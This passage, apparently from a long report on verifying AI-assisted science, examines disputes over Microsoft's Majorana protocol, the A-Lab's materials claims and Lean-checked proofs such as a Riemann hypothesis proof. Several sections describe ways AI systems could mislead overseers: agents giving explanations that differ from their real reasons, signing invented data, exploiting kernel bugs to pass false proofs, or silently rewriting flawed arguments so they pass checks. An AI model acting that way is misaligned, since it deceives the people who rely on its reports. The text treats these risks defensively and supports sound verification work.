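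Legg (2025), in *Comment on "InAs-Al hybrid devices passing the topological gap protocol"*, reran Microsoft's public code on its public data. One device, measured in magnetic fields from 1.4 to 2.8 tesla, passed because of a region near 2 tesla. When Legg gave the software only the measurements from 1.8 to 2.8 tesla, the device failed, even though that range still included the region.

The outcome changed because of how the software tests whether a wire has an energy gap, a minimum energy needed to disturb its superconducting state. A gapped wire should carry almost no current from one end to the other at low voltage. Measured currents are never exactly zero, so the software counts a reading as zero if it is below 5% of the largest reading in the data set. Removing the readings below 1.8 tesla lowered the largest reading, and therefore the threshold, so some readings that had counted as zero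 no longer did.

Legg also found that the width of the magnetic-field range varied fivefold between Microsoft's devices, with no clear explanation, and asked whether Microsoft had other data sets it had not reported. Microsoft had estimated the error rate from simulations, which it analysed with a different version of the code from the one it used on real devices. When Legg ran the real-device version on the simulations, it passed some wires that should have failed.

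The dispute soon spread to a more important paper. In February 2025 Microsoft announced a chip based on Majorana modes and reported in *Nature* that it had read out the quantum state of such a device. *Nature*'s editors attached a note saying that the results were not evidence for Majorana modes in those devices. The paper showed the protocol's coloured maps but not the electrical measurements used to make them, which Microsoft had deposited online. Legg plotted those measurements in *On the robustness of topological gap detection via transport* (June 2026) and saw signs of disorder and no clear gap. In one device the protocol had found a gap at the setting shown in the *Nature* paper but none in the same region at another setting.

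Microsoft denied this from the start. *Response to recent comments on Phys. Rev. B 107, 245423 (2023)* (2025) maintains that the measurements do show a gap and that direct tests found little disorder. In a reply printed with Legg's 2026 comment, Microsoft's team adds that it used the protocol only to find promising settings. The main evidence was a separate measurement of the device's capacitance, which switched between two values in a pattern the team says a gapless wire could not produce. The team also admits a programming error that Legg found. Correcting it changed the estimated gap by less than 5 millionths of an electronvolt at over 96% of the points and revealed one more region that passed the protocol.

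Legg has the better case on the protocol, because a test of a wire should not depend on how much surrounding data the software receives. But a good device can still pass a bad test, and Legg has not offered a full alternative explanation of the capacitance signal. Because the data were public, one outsider could raise these problems within weeks, but his comment then spent nearly 13 months in review at *Nature*. The two sides still disagree about what the devices contain.

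### The A-Lab's 41 new materials

In November 2023 a team at Berkeley reported that the A-Lab, its robotic laboratory, had made 41 new materials from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software chose the recipes and decided from X-ray measurements whether each attempt had worked. The next experiment could begin without a human chemist approving the previous result.

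A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at particular angles, which depend on how its atoms are arranged. A plot of intensity against angle therefore shows a pattern of peaks that can be used to identify the crystal, and a mixture of compounds produces several overlapping patterns. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the laboratory's software interpreted these patterns. For each target compound, the software trained a neural network on 200 simulated variations of the target's pattern and 200 for each known compound that might turn up. To identify a sample, it ran 100 versions of that network, each with half of certain connections switched off at random, and took the most common answer.

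A second program then calculated the pattern that those compounds should produce. It adjusted details such as the spacing of the atoms and the share of each compound until the calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. If the target made up more than half of the sample, the software recorded a success. Otherwise the robots tried another recipe. They tested 353 recipes in all, and about 30% worked.

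The system had no measured fingerprint for any target, so it relied on fingerprints simulated from databases of theoretical calculations. Those calculations put each kind of atom in its own fixed positions, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. In many real crystals, two metals share the same positions at random. If chemists already know the disordered version of a crystal, making it again is not a discovery.

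In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed all the A-Lab's claimed materials and concluded that none was new. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 compounds that the Berkeley team had classed as full successes, and several compounds had more than one.

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
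|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measurement very badly | 18 |
| The team had replaced the predicted structure with a shuffled one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are in the predicted order | 24 |
| Other chemists had already reported the compound | 3 |

One target contained three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom, in a fixed order. That order should have produced an extra peak near 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had none. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the spacing of the atoms changes steadily with the proportion. The spacing in the A-Lab's sample was about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, as expected for a random mixture with the target's composition. Chemists have studied such mixtures for years. Five other compounds reported as new were relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

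Leeman and colleagues did this without the original numerical data, by tracing the published graphs. Their software had trouble following the green dots that marked the data, so they traced the fitted curve and the plotted difference between the fit and the data, then added the two. They acknowledged that the result was poorer than the original data would have been. A single diffraction pattern is only a few thousand numbers, so the Berkeley team could easily have published all of its patterns as text files.

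Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley team, initially replied that a person could analyse the patterns better than the software, and that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The team published a formal *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) in January 2026, more than two years after the paper. They wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. After reanalysing the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and found the other four inconclusive. They also removed a zinc compound from the targets, leaving 57, because it had been in the system's training data by mistake.

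The two sides' counts differ so much partly because they count different things. The corrected paper counts a partly shuffled version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues asked whether the A-Lab had made anything that chemists did not already have. The critics were largely right about novelty, which had made the headlines. Nobody disputes that the robots carried out 353 recipes with little help. The weak step was interpretation, because the software looked for evidence of the target but did too little to rule out familiar compounds that would explain the same pattern.

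### Predicted crystals by the million

On the same day in 2023, Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, an AI system, had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, of which it judged about 380,000 to be the most stable. DeepMind staff co-wrote the A-Lab paper, and the A-Lab had checked its targets against DeepMind's data. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recounts that two materials scientists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Leeman and colleagues looked at a small part of the GNoME list and noticed the same confusion between ordered and shuffled crystals. Neither critique shows that most of the predictions are wrong, since nobody has tried to make most of them.

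*From prediction to realization*, a 2026 review, reports that AI has identified millions of stable structures, of which chemists had made only several hundred. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tested 34 compounds from three other large databases. Their group includes James Hamlin, who had examined Dias's data. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and measured what formed. Only three were new compounds with a predicted ordered structure. Ten were disordered versions of the predicted structures, and 11 separated into mixtures of other compounds. Another method might produce compounds that arc melting did not, so 3 in 34 is not a final success rate.

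Some predictions do much better than others. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite an earlier project that concentrated on one well-understood family of compounds and made 15 of the 16 it attempted, and another, on sulphides and selenides, that made none of 15. They also suggest filtering targets with a model that estimates the chance of shuffling from the chemical formula alone. The model gave their three new compounds chances of 20% or less, and gave most of the targets that came out shuffled more than 50%.

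Checking novelty takes separate work. The group learned only from a later, more thorough literature search that three of the 34 targets were known compounds. Microsoft had a similar problem with MatterGen, an AI system that designs materials. Its showcase was a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, which chemists then made in a disordered form. Juelsholt showed in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the compound had first been made in 1971 and was in MatterGen's training data.

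### What raw data means when an AI system runs the work

In a traditional laboratory, raw data usually means instrument files and a notebook. An AI system that runs experiments also makes thousands of small decisions, and a critic may need to check any of them. The disputes above suggest what a laboratory should keep:

| Record | What a critic can check with it | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
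| Instrument files before processing | Whether the published curve follows from the measurements | Dias |
| Exact code, settings and data ranges | Whether another reasonable choice changes the verdict | Microsoft's protocol |
| Discarded runs and readings | Whether the authors selected the results that fitted | Majorana paper of 2018 |
| Training data | Whether the system had already seen the answer | A-Lab, MatterGen |
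| Log of every action | Which explanations the system considered and when it stopped looking | A-Lab |

Automated work makes raw data more important, because each stage of software discards information. Microsoft's protocol reduced thousands of electrical readings to a coloured map and then to a pass result, which alone could not have revealed the disorder that Legg described. The A-Lab's critics likewise needed the diffraction peaks, not just a list of the compounds its software had identified.

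The log should record the commands an AI agent ran, the files it opened and the version of the model. An agent can write a fluent explanation of why it rejected a sample, but that explanation may not match what determined the choice. A laboratory cannot rely on rerunning the agent to find out, because the agent may choose differently the second time or its owner may have withdrawn the model.

About 250 of the A-Lab's 353 recipes did not produce their target. The X-ray patterns from these failed runs could help outsiders work out which compounds the software tends to misidentify. Storing all the data costs little in a chemistry laboratory but is impossible in some other fields. The detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, for instance, discard the data from nearly all collisions within a fraction of a second, so the record has to include the rules for discarding them.

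### Signed instrument records

Critics also need some assurance that the files they receive are the ones the instrument produced. One way to provide it is to have the instrument sign each file. When a measurement ends, the instrument calculates a hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes completely if even one reading is changed. It then signs the hash with a secret key stored in its hardware. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which instrument signed the file and that nobody has altered it since.

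Each record can also include the hash of the record before it, so that removing a record breaks the chain. The laboratory sends the latest hash to an outside archive every day to stop anybody from rebuilding the whole chain later. Nobody can work out the measurements from a hash, so a company can deposit hashes immediately even if it wants to keep its data or its AI model private.

Signed records would have shortened the argument over Dias's data. Hirsch might still have waited 13 months for the numbers, but he could have checked them against hashes from 2020 on the day they arrived. In the Majorana case, critics could have seen from an unbroken chain of records that the group had taken more measurements than it published.

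An AI agent should not be able to use the signing key, because it could then sign invented files. The key should stay inside the X-ray machine or the voltmeter, and the agent should receive only copies of the signed files.

A valid signature does not prove what was in the instrument. An agent that controls a robot arm could measure the same jar twice under two labels, and a person could feed an artificial signal into a detector. A signature also does not reveal a faulty instrument, since OPERA's master clock would have signed all its wrong times. Genuine measurements can also be misinterpreted. BICEP2's swirls and the A-Lab's X-ray patterns were genuine, and signing them would not have changed either dispute.

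A chain of records covers only the instruments registered in it. A team could test its samples on an unregistered machine, then run only the ones that worked on the registered machine. A journal could require laboratories to register every instrument they own, but somebody would still have to visit the laboratories and count the instruments.

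## Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a certificate can settle whether a proof is correct. This is more than a signed data file can do, because the file shows that nobody has altered a measurement but people still have to work out what the measurement means. Checking the certificate takes the same effort whether the proof came from an expert, a beginner or a computer that tried a billion wrong ones first. The same is true of checking the prime factors of a long number.

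An ordinary published proof is much harder to check than a formal one, because its author leaves out steps that an expert could fill in. The reader therefore has to be an expert, and even experts sometimes assume that a missing step works when it does not. A formal proof contains every step, down to the basic rules of logic, so a computer can check it.

The obstacle to machine-checked proofs used to be the labour of writing them. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In 2026 AI systems took over much of this work. Anthropic announced in September that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician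 with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own papers.

### Lean and its kernel

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular language for formal proofs among mathematicians. overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction for beginners, starts with a theorem that says 2 equals 2:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  sorry
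```

The theorem's name is `two_eq_two`, its statement is `2 = 2`, and its proof goes after `by`. Here, `sorry` is a placeholder for the missing proof, and Lean accepts the placeholder with a warning. Replacing `sorry` with `rfl` completes the proof. `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. The same proof would fail if the statement were `2 = 3`.

Lean uses a small program called the kernel to accept or reject proofs. Long proofs have too many steps to write by hand, so mathematicians use other software, and now AI systems, to generate them. None of that software has to be trustworthy, because the kernel checks whatever it produces.

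Proofs in Lean can use Mathlib, a shared library that more than 700 people have built since 2017. It holds nearly 300,000 theorems, so an author can cite a standard result instead of proving it again. It also has over 100,000 definitions, which matter even more for vetting because the kernel cannot detect a definition that differs from the intended one. If a file defines "prime" wrongly, a proof about prime numbers can pass the check without establishing the intended result.

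### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at certain points of the complex plane, where each point has a real and an imaginary part. The zeros at the negative even numbers are easy to find. The hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly ½. If so, mathematicians know as precisely as possible how much the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value.

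On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, describes the release as 175,187 files of Lean code without a single comment. Alpöge decided not to publish a written version, which had run past 250,000 pages. He said he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument himself.

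Most of the usual signs counted against the proof. People announce proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong. Anthropic had made its stock-market debut the day before. Alpöge's four-page note described the argument only in fragments, and an expert quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* thought it read like the work of an insane person. The expert added, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

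That reason was enough, because the author's motives and prose style do not affect whether a kernel accepts a proof. By the next day the volunteers who maintain Lean and Mathlib had declared "full confidence" in the proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that on 20 November Ravi Vakil of Stanford University also posted a 940-page draft of an ordinary proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people, with the help of AI models, had reported problems.

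The volunteers had a checklist for Alpöge's proof. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean code in a Xena blog post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The questions are whether the formal statement matches what its author means, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it depends on a bug in Lean's kernel.

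### Reading the statement

Buzzard illustrates the danger with Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. Somebody could easily write this in Lean for all natural numbers a, b and c. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that version is false. Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement.

An author would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, "every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true, because no such primes exist. An AI system asked to prove a badly worded theorem might succeed for a similar reason, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

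The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was the safest part of the release, because Alpöge used a definition already in Mathlib that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. It states that if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes each condition in turn to show what it does. Without the condition on negative even numbers, the statement is false, because zeta is zero at −2, whose real part is not ½.

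The condition that s is not 1 was missing when the mathematician David Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. Zeta has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary one there. If that value had been 0, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. It turned out to be about −0.977, so the condition makes no difference. Even so, experts had overlooked a possible flaw in a one-line statement of a famous problem.

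Alpöge's release also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of zeta that describe, for example, how many primes end in 7. Mathlib defines these functions, but the three statements about them came with the release, so they had not received the same scrutiny. Two of them correctly cover only points whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Either would have been false if it had included points with a real part of 0, because some L-functions have zeros there. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to an explanation of why the statements correctly express the hypothesis. The name can still mislead, because mathematicians often apply "generalized Riemann hypothesis" to broader families of functions that these statements do not cover.

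All the statements in the release take up about twenty lines, which a number theorist who knows Lean can read in one sitting. By contrast, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and understanding its statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them. A careless error in a definition would often make such a theorem false, so the proof does count as evidence, but it is weaker than what supports the Riemann hypothesis.

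Sometimes it is easy to see that the code doesn't match the paper. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 results, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code was one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code verified the paper's main result, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

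### Compiling the code

When Lean compiles a file, it works through the code and sends each theorem to the kernel. Buzzard advises compiling AI-written code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because the code could in theory delete the user's files. Size is a more common problem. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

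People could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without using Anthropic's computers. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology kept a public log of every test and its result. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Sutherland also confirmed that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which ruled out a doctored library. By the following afternoon, dozens of people had compiled the code and produced the same exported proof.

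Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool built on the same family of AI models that had helped to make the proof. The evidence comes from the checking programs rather than from Claude's opinion of the proof, which could have repeated the models' earlier errors. Sutherland published the programs' logs, the exported proof and its hashes so that others could test the same file. Anyone whose computer has about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the fastest check without compiling anything. It takes less than four minutes on a powerful machine, whereas finding the proof took about six weeks by Alpöge's timeline, from 6 October to 16 November.

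Larger proofs may be harder for outsiders to check. De Moura reports that one project already exceeds 50 million lines, that some mathematicians are proposing libraries of more than a billion, and that current methods of running outside kernels will not work at that size.

### Matching the proof to the statement

Lean code can change how Lean interprets a statement, so a theorem might mean something quite different from what it appears to mean. The code can also add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. For example, someone could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line.

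A tool called Comparator guards against both tricks. According to the Lean reference manual, a person first writes the theorem's statement in a separate trusted file, called the challenge. Comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox and exports it as plain data. It then checks the data with Lean's kernel and compares the theorem with the challenge, both outside the sandbox, where the submitted code can no longer interfere.

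For Alpöge's proof, the challenge contained the five theorems with their proofs left blank and imported only Mathlib. Sutherland ran con-leche and Comparator on it. Con-leche, which has its own comparison tool, had matched all five statements by 21:19 UTC on 20 November, and Comparator had matched them by 22:05. Sutherland also found that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

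The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof at 13:55 UTC on 21 November, less than a day after Sutherland's copy had compiled. One check was still running. After matching the statements, Comparator checks the whole proof with Lean's own kernel, which is slow because it cannot divide the work among processors. Maier reports that this check had not finished on the morning of 22 November, and that Buzzard had said he was waiting for it. The unfinished check probably mattered little by then, because Lean's kernel had already accepted every file separately and other kernels had accepted the whole proof.

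On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten proof that made the full test much easier. It had about 76,000 lines and was some 220 times shorter than the original. Comparator ran it through six kernels in five hours, and all six accepted it. The new proof kept the wording of the five theorems but used a different edition of Mathlib, and Sutherland noted that nobody had formally checked that the underlying definitions were equivalent.

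### Ruling out a kernel bug

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language.

De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel had failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but Kumar had used a week-old copy that had a different bug. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of the bug report. Lean's release notes for 22 July describe an earlier kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and a researcher at OpenAI soon found several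 more with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity.

Lawrence Paulson, who helped create the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (30 July 2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the bugs found by OpenAI's system. That largely answers Paulson's objection, although people had deliberately searched for those bugs, and nobody had tried to use them to pass off a false theorem.

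Kernel bugs are more worrying when AI systems write the proofs, because a system that keeps trying until the kernel accepts something may find a bug before it finds a proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an AI agent try this without being told to. But the agents are clearly capable of finding such bugs, so it would be unwise to depend on their good behaviour.

The developers responded by adding checkers. In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean would come with four extra kernels and a command that runs a proof through all of them. One of the kernels, con-leche, comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is free of contradictions. This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche itself, but not in the software that turns its code into a working program. Joachim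 Breitner, who led the project, therefore also had AI translate con-leche into another programming language. The translation, con-ron, relies on different underlying software, so the two are unlikely to share such a fault.

Sutherland's log for 20 November shows how the main kernels dealt with Alpöge's proof:

| Kernel | How it differs | Result | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's own | The official kernel | Accepted all 175,187 files | about 18:17 |
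| nanoda | Written separately | Accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes | 19:05 |
| con-leche | Has a proof of its own correctness | Accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds | 21:19 |
| lean4lean | Closely follows Lean's own | Accepted all 175,187 files | about 21:55 |

On five files, lean4lean at first reached its step limit, but it accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. According to the communities' statement, con-ron had also accepted the proof by the next day.

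The four kernels are only partly independent. The July bug in Lean's official kernel was also in lean4lean, because its author had copied that part of the design, so agreement between those two adds the least assurance. Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof that it is correct, under Breitner's close supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, so a bug in the kernel could have let through a faulty one. But a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would also have had to get past nanoda, which shares neither con-leche's author nor the official kernel's code. It is possible but very unlikely that an error got past all four.

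The mathematician Benjamin Friedman makes a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but considers this basically an appeal to authority, because he has not convinced himself by studying them. Nearly everyone who accepts the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is in the same position, and Buzzard himself says that nobody yet knows why the theorem is true. But this authority is unusually easy to test, because a doubter can download the proof and check it with a new kernel they have written, without knowing any number theory.

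### A Lean proof that differed from the paper

When a result comes with both a paper and a Lean proof, the two may not contain the same argument. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down after a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The company published a long written proof along with Lean code, and a reader could easily assume that Lean had checked the paper.

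Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the code and found that the two differ. They blame the way AI systems translate proofs. A system reads the written argument, writes a version in Lean, and revises it until Lean accepts the result. Nothing in this procedure requires the final version to follow the original. If the original contains a mistake, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

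They demonstrated this with school algebra. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more. They supplied a faulty proof of this, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The factoring is wrong, because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factored one equals −1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. A person who knew only that the translation had passed might conclude that the faulty argument was sound.

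Bastounis and colleagues describe in detail two differences between OpenAI's paper and its Lean code. The first is in a lemma, an intermediate result, that limits the size of a function and its derivatives, or rates of change. Taking derivatives repeatedly gives finer information about how a function varies. To control m derivatives of the output, the paper's lemma needs information about m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5. The Lean result is weaker because it assumes more to reach a similar conclusion. The second difference is in a limit on the effect of the fluid's pressure. The Lean code proves a different inequality from the paper's, using a different method, and neither inequality clearly implies the other.

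They do not say that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, so the differences do not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. The differences do matter to a mathematician who wants to use the lemma as the paper states it, because Lean has not checked that version. OpenAI described the code as formalizing "the results presented in" the paper. That could mean only the main theorems, but a list of the numbered statements Lean had checked would have prevented the confusion.

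Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving ambiguities in ordinary language can be harder than any problem a computer can solve. This worst-case limit does not stop people or AI systems from comparing a particular paper with a particular piece of code. When asked to look for differences, GPT-6 Astra reported each of the two in a little over three minutes, though confirming them by hand took much longer. An author could run such a comparison before publishing.

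Alpöge avoided the problem by releasing no written proof, as Torres notes. It will recur in the opposite direction when mathematicians write a readable version, because Lean will have checked the code but not their account of it.

### Deductions and facts

A machine-checked proof shows that a conclusion follows from certain definitions and axioms. That is enough for the Riemann hypothesis, which is about numbers. The Navier-Stokes theorem establishes that solutions of certain equations can break down, but those equations treat a fluid as perfectly smooth at every scale, and real water consists of molecules. The theorem therefore does not show that water in a pipe will ever behave this way.

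Claims in the natural sciences usually combine deductions with measurements, and Lean can check only the deductions. For example, Lean could check that the formula for energy loss in Cohen and Glashow's argument against faster-than-light neutrinos follows from their assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold in nature or whether OPERA had measured the neutrinos' energies correctly. Similarly, even if somebody proved that the A-Lab's software calculates X-ray patterns without error, the software would still misidentify a compound that was missing from its list.

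## Theoretical results that people do not yet understand

Theoretical physicists often work on questions that experiments cannot answer, and the proof assistant Lean cannot check their assumptions. So they test a new result by looking for conflicts with what they already know.

A pendulum shows how this works. Suppose somebody proposes this formula for the time one full swing takes:

T = 2π√(L/g) × (1 + θ²/16)

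L is the pendulum's length, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and θ is the starting angle in radians. The units are right, because the square root of L/g has units of seconds. The symmetry is also right, because starting on the left instead of the right changes the sign of θ but not of θ². The formula also gives the right result in a known limit. For very small swings, the bracket approaches 1 and the formula reduces to the one taught in schools.

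Physicists would next compute a special case numerically, such as a swing that starts at 90 degrees. The computed swing takes 18% longer than a tiny one, while the formula gives 15%. The formula is an approximation that gets worse as the swing grows, which none of the earlier checks could have revealed. Deriving the time from the pendulum's energy instead of the forces on it would also have exposed the missing terms.

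### A formula that GPT-5.2 guessed

Physicists used the same kinds of check on one of the first theoretical results to come largely from an AI system. Gluons carry the strong nuclear force, and each has plus or minus helicity, depending on how it spins about its direction of travel. A scattering amplitude is a number whose square gives the probability that a particular collision has a particular outcome. To calculate one, physicists add up Feynman diagrams, which represent the ways the particles can interact. They generally assumed that diagrams without loops, the simplest kind, add up to zero when exactly one of four or more gluons has minus helicity. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues found an exception in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026).

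The usual argument that the amplitude is zero relies on counting. Each gluon has a polarization, which must pair with another polarization or with a momentum to contribute to the amplitude. Part of each polarization is an arbitrary choice, and when only one gluon is minus, physicists can choose so that no two polarizations pair. Each of the n polarizations then needs a momentum, but a diagram supplies at most n − 2, so the amplitude is zero. This argument does not apply when the gluons are "half-collinear", meaning that one of the two parts that make up each momentum points the same way for all of them, because the choice then involves dividing by zero.

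No collider can test this exception, because it requires either momenta that are complex numbers or a spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space.

In the half-collinear case, what remains of each gluon's momentum is an arrow on a flat page. Guevara and colleagues worked out the amplitudes for three, four, five and six gluons, and the one for six had 32 terms. They then considered only cases where a straight line through the arrows' common starting point separates the minus gluon's arrow, number 1, from all the others. There, each amplitude reduced to a short product. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, proposed a formula for any number of gluons:

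A = F₂ × F₃ × … × Fₙ₋₁, where Fₘ = ½ [sign(m, m+1) + sign(1, 2…m)]

Here sign(a, b) is +1 or −1, depending on which side of arrow a the arrow b lies on, and 2…m means the sum of arrows 2 to m. Every factor is −1, 0 or 1, so the amplitude is too.

A pattern that holds in four cases can fail in the fifth. When straight lines join every pair of points marked on a circle, two, three, four and five points divide the circle into at most 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give at most 31, not 32. The gluon formula therefore needed a proof, and an internal OpenAI model produced one after running for 12 hours, according to the Harvard Gazette (2026). The physicists then spent a week breaking down the proof, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper.

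The proof uses a recursion, a rule that builds the amplitude for many gluons out of pieces with fewer. One type of term in the recursion always vanishes when the line separates arrow 1 from the rest. Then only one way of dividing the gluons contributes, and rewriting its term gives the formula. The headline of OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) overstates GPT-5.2's role, since GPT-5.2 guessed the formula and a different model proved it.

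### How much the gluon checks prove

Readers can check the smallest case themselves. For three gluons, the formula gives ½ [sign(2, 3) + sign(1, 2)]. Momentum is conserved, so the three arrows add to zero and form a triangle when laid end to end. Anyone walking around a triangle turns the same way at every corner, so the two signs are equal and the formula reduces to sign(1, 2), the known answer.

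Guevara and colleagues also checked the formula against general rules:

| Check | What a correct formula must do |
|---|---|
| Soft theorem | As one gluon's energy falls to zero, give the amplitude for the remaining gluons times a known factor |
| U(1) decoupling | Give amplitudes that add up to zero when one gluon takes every possible place in the order, because gluons would ignore a photon in its position |
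| Cyclic symmetry | Give the same answer wherever the numbering round the ring of gluons starts |

The soft theorem and U(1) decoupling are real tests, because the formula does not obviously satisfy them. Cyclic symmetry is a weaker test, because the formula applies only where gluon 1 is the one that differs from the others, and the team used the symmetry to extend it to the other cases.

The proof, the examples with three to six gluons and the check by hand all start from the same recursion, so an error in it could have affected all of them. But the method behind the recursion dates from 1988, and the soft theorem does not depend on the recursion. Together, the checks make a mistake in the formula very unlikely.

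Other physicists have begun to use the result. Miller (2026) accepts it in a footnote to a long specialist review, *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory*, though the main text still lists these amplitudes as zero. Miller was writing another paper with Guevara at the time, so this confirmation is not fully independent. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) uses the same loophole to extend the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

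### A quantum theory of gravity

A correct formula for gluons changes little outside a small field, but a quantum theory of gravity would be one of the greatest results in physics. In November 2026, the Stanford physicist Chandrasekaran proposed one in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026), which credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to develop several of the calculations and proofs over many months. The work used about 400 million tokens, the fragments of text that such models process, and OpenAI paid for the computing.

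The preprint's most striking check concerns the entropy of black holes, which measures how many hidden arrangements a black hole could have. For a large black hole that does not rotate, the predicted entropy at a fixed mass is

S = s + (106/45) × log s + smaller terms

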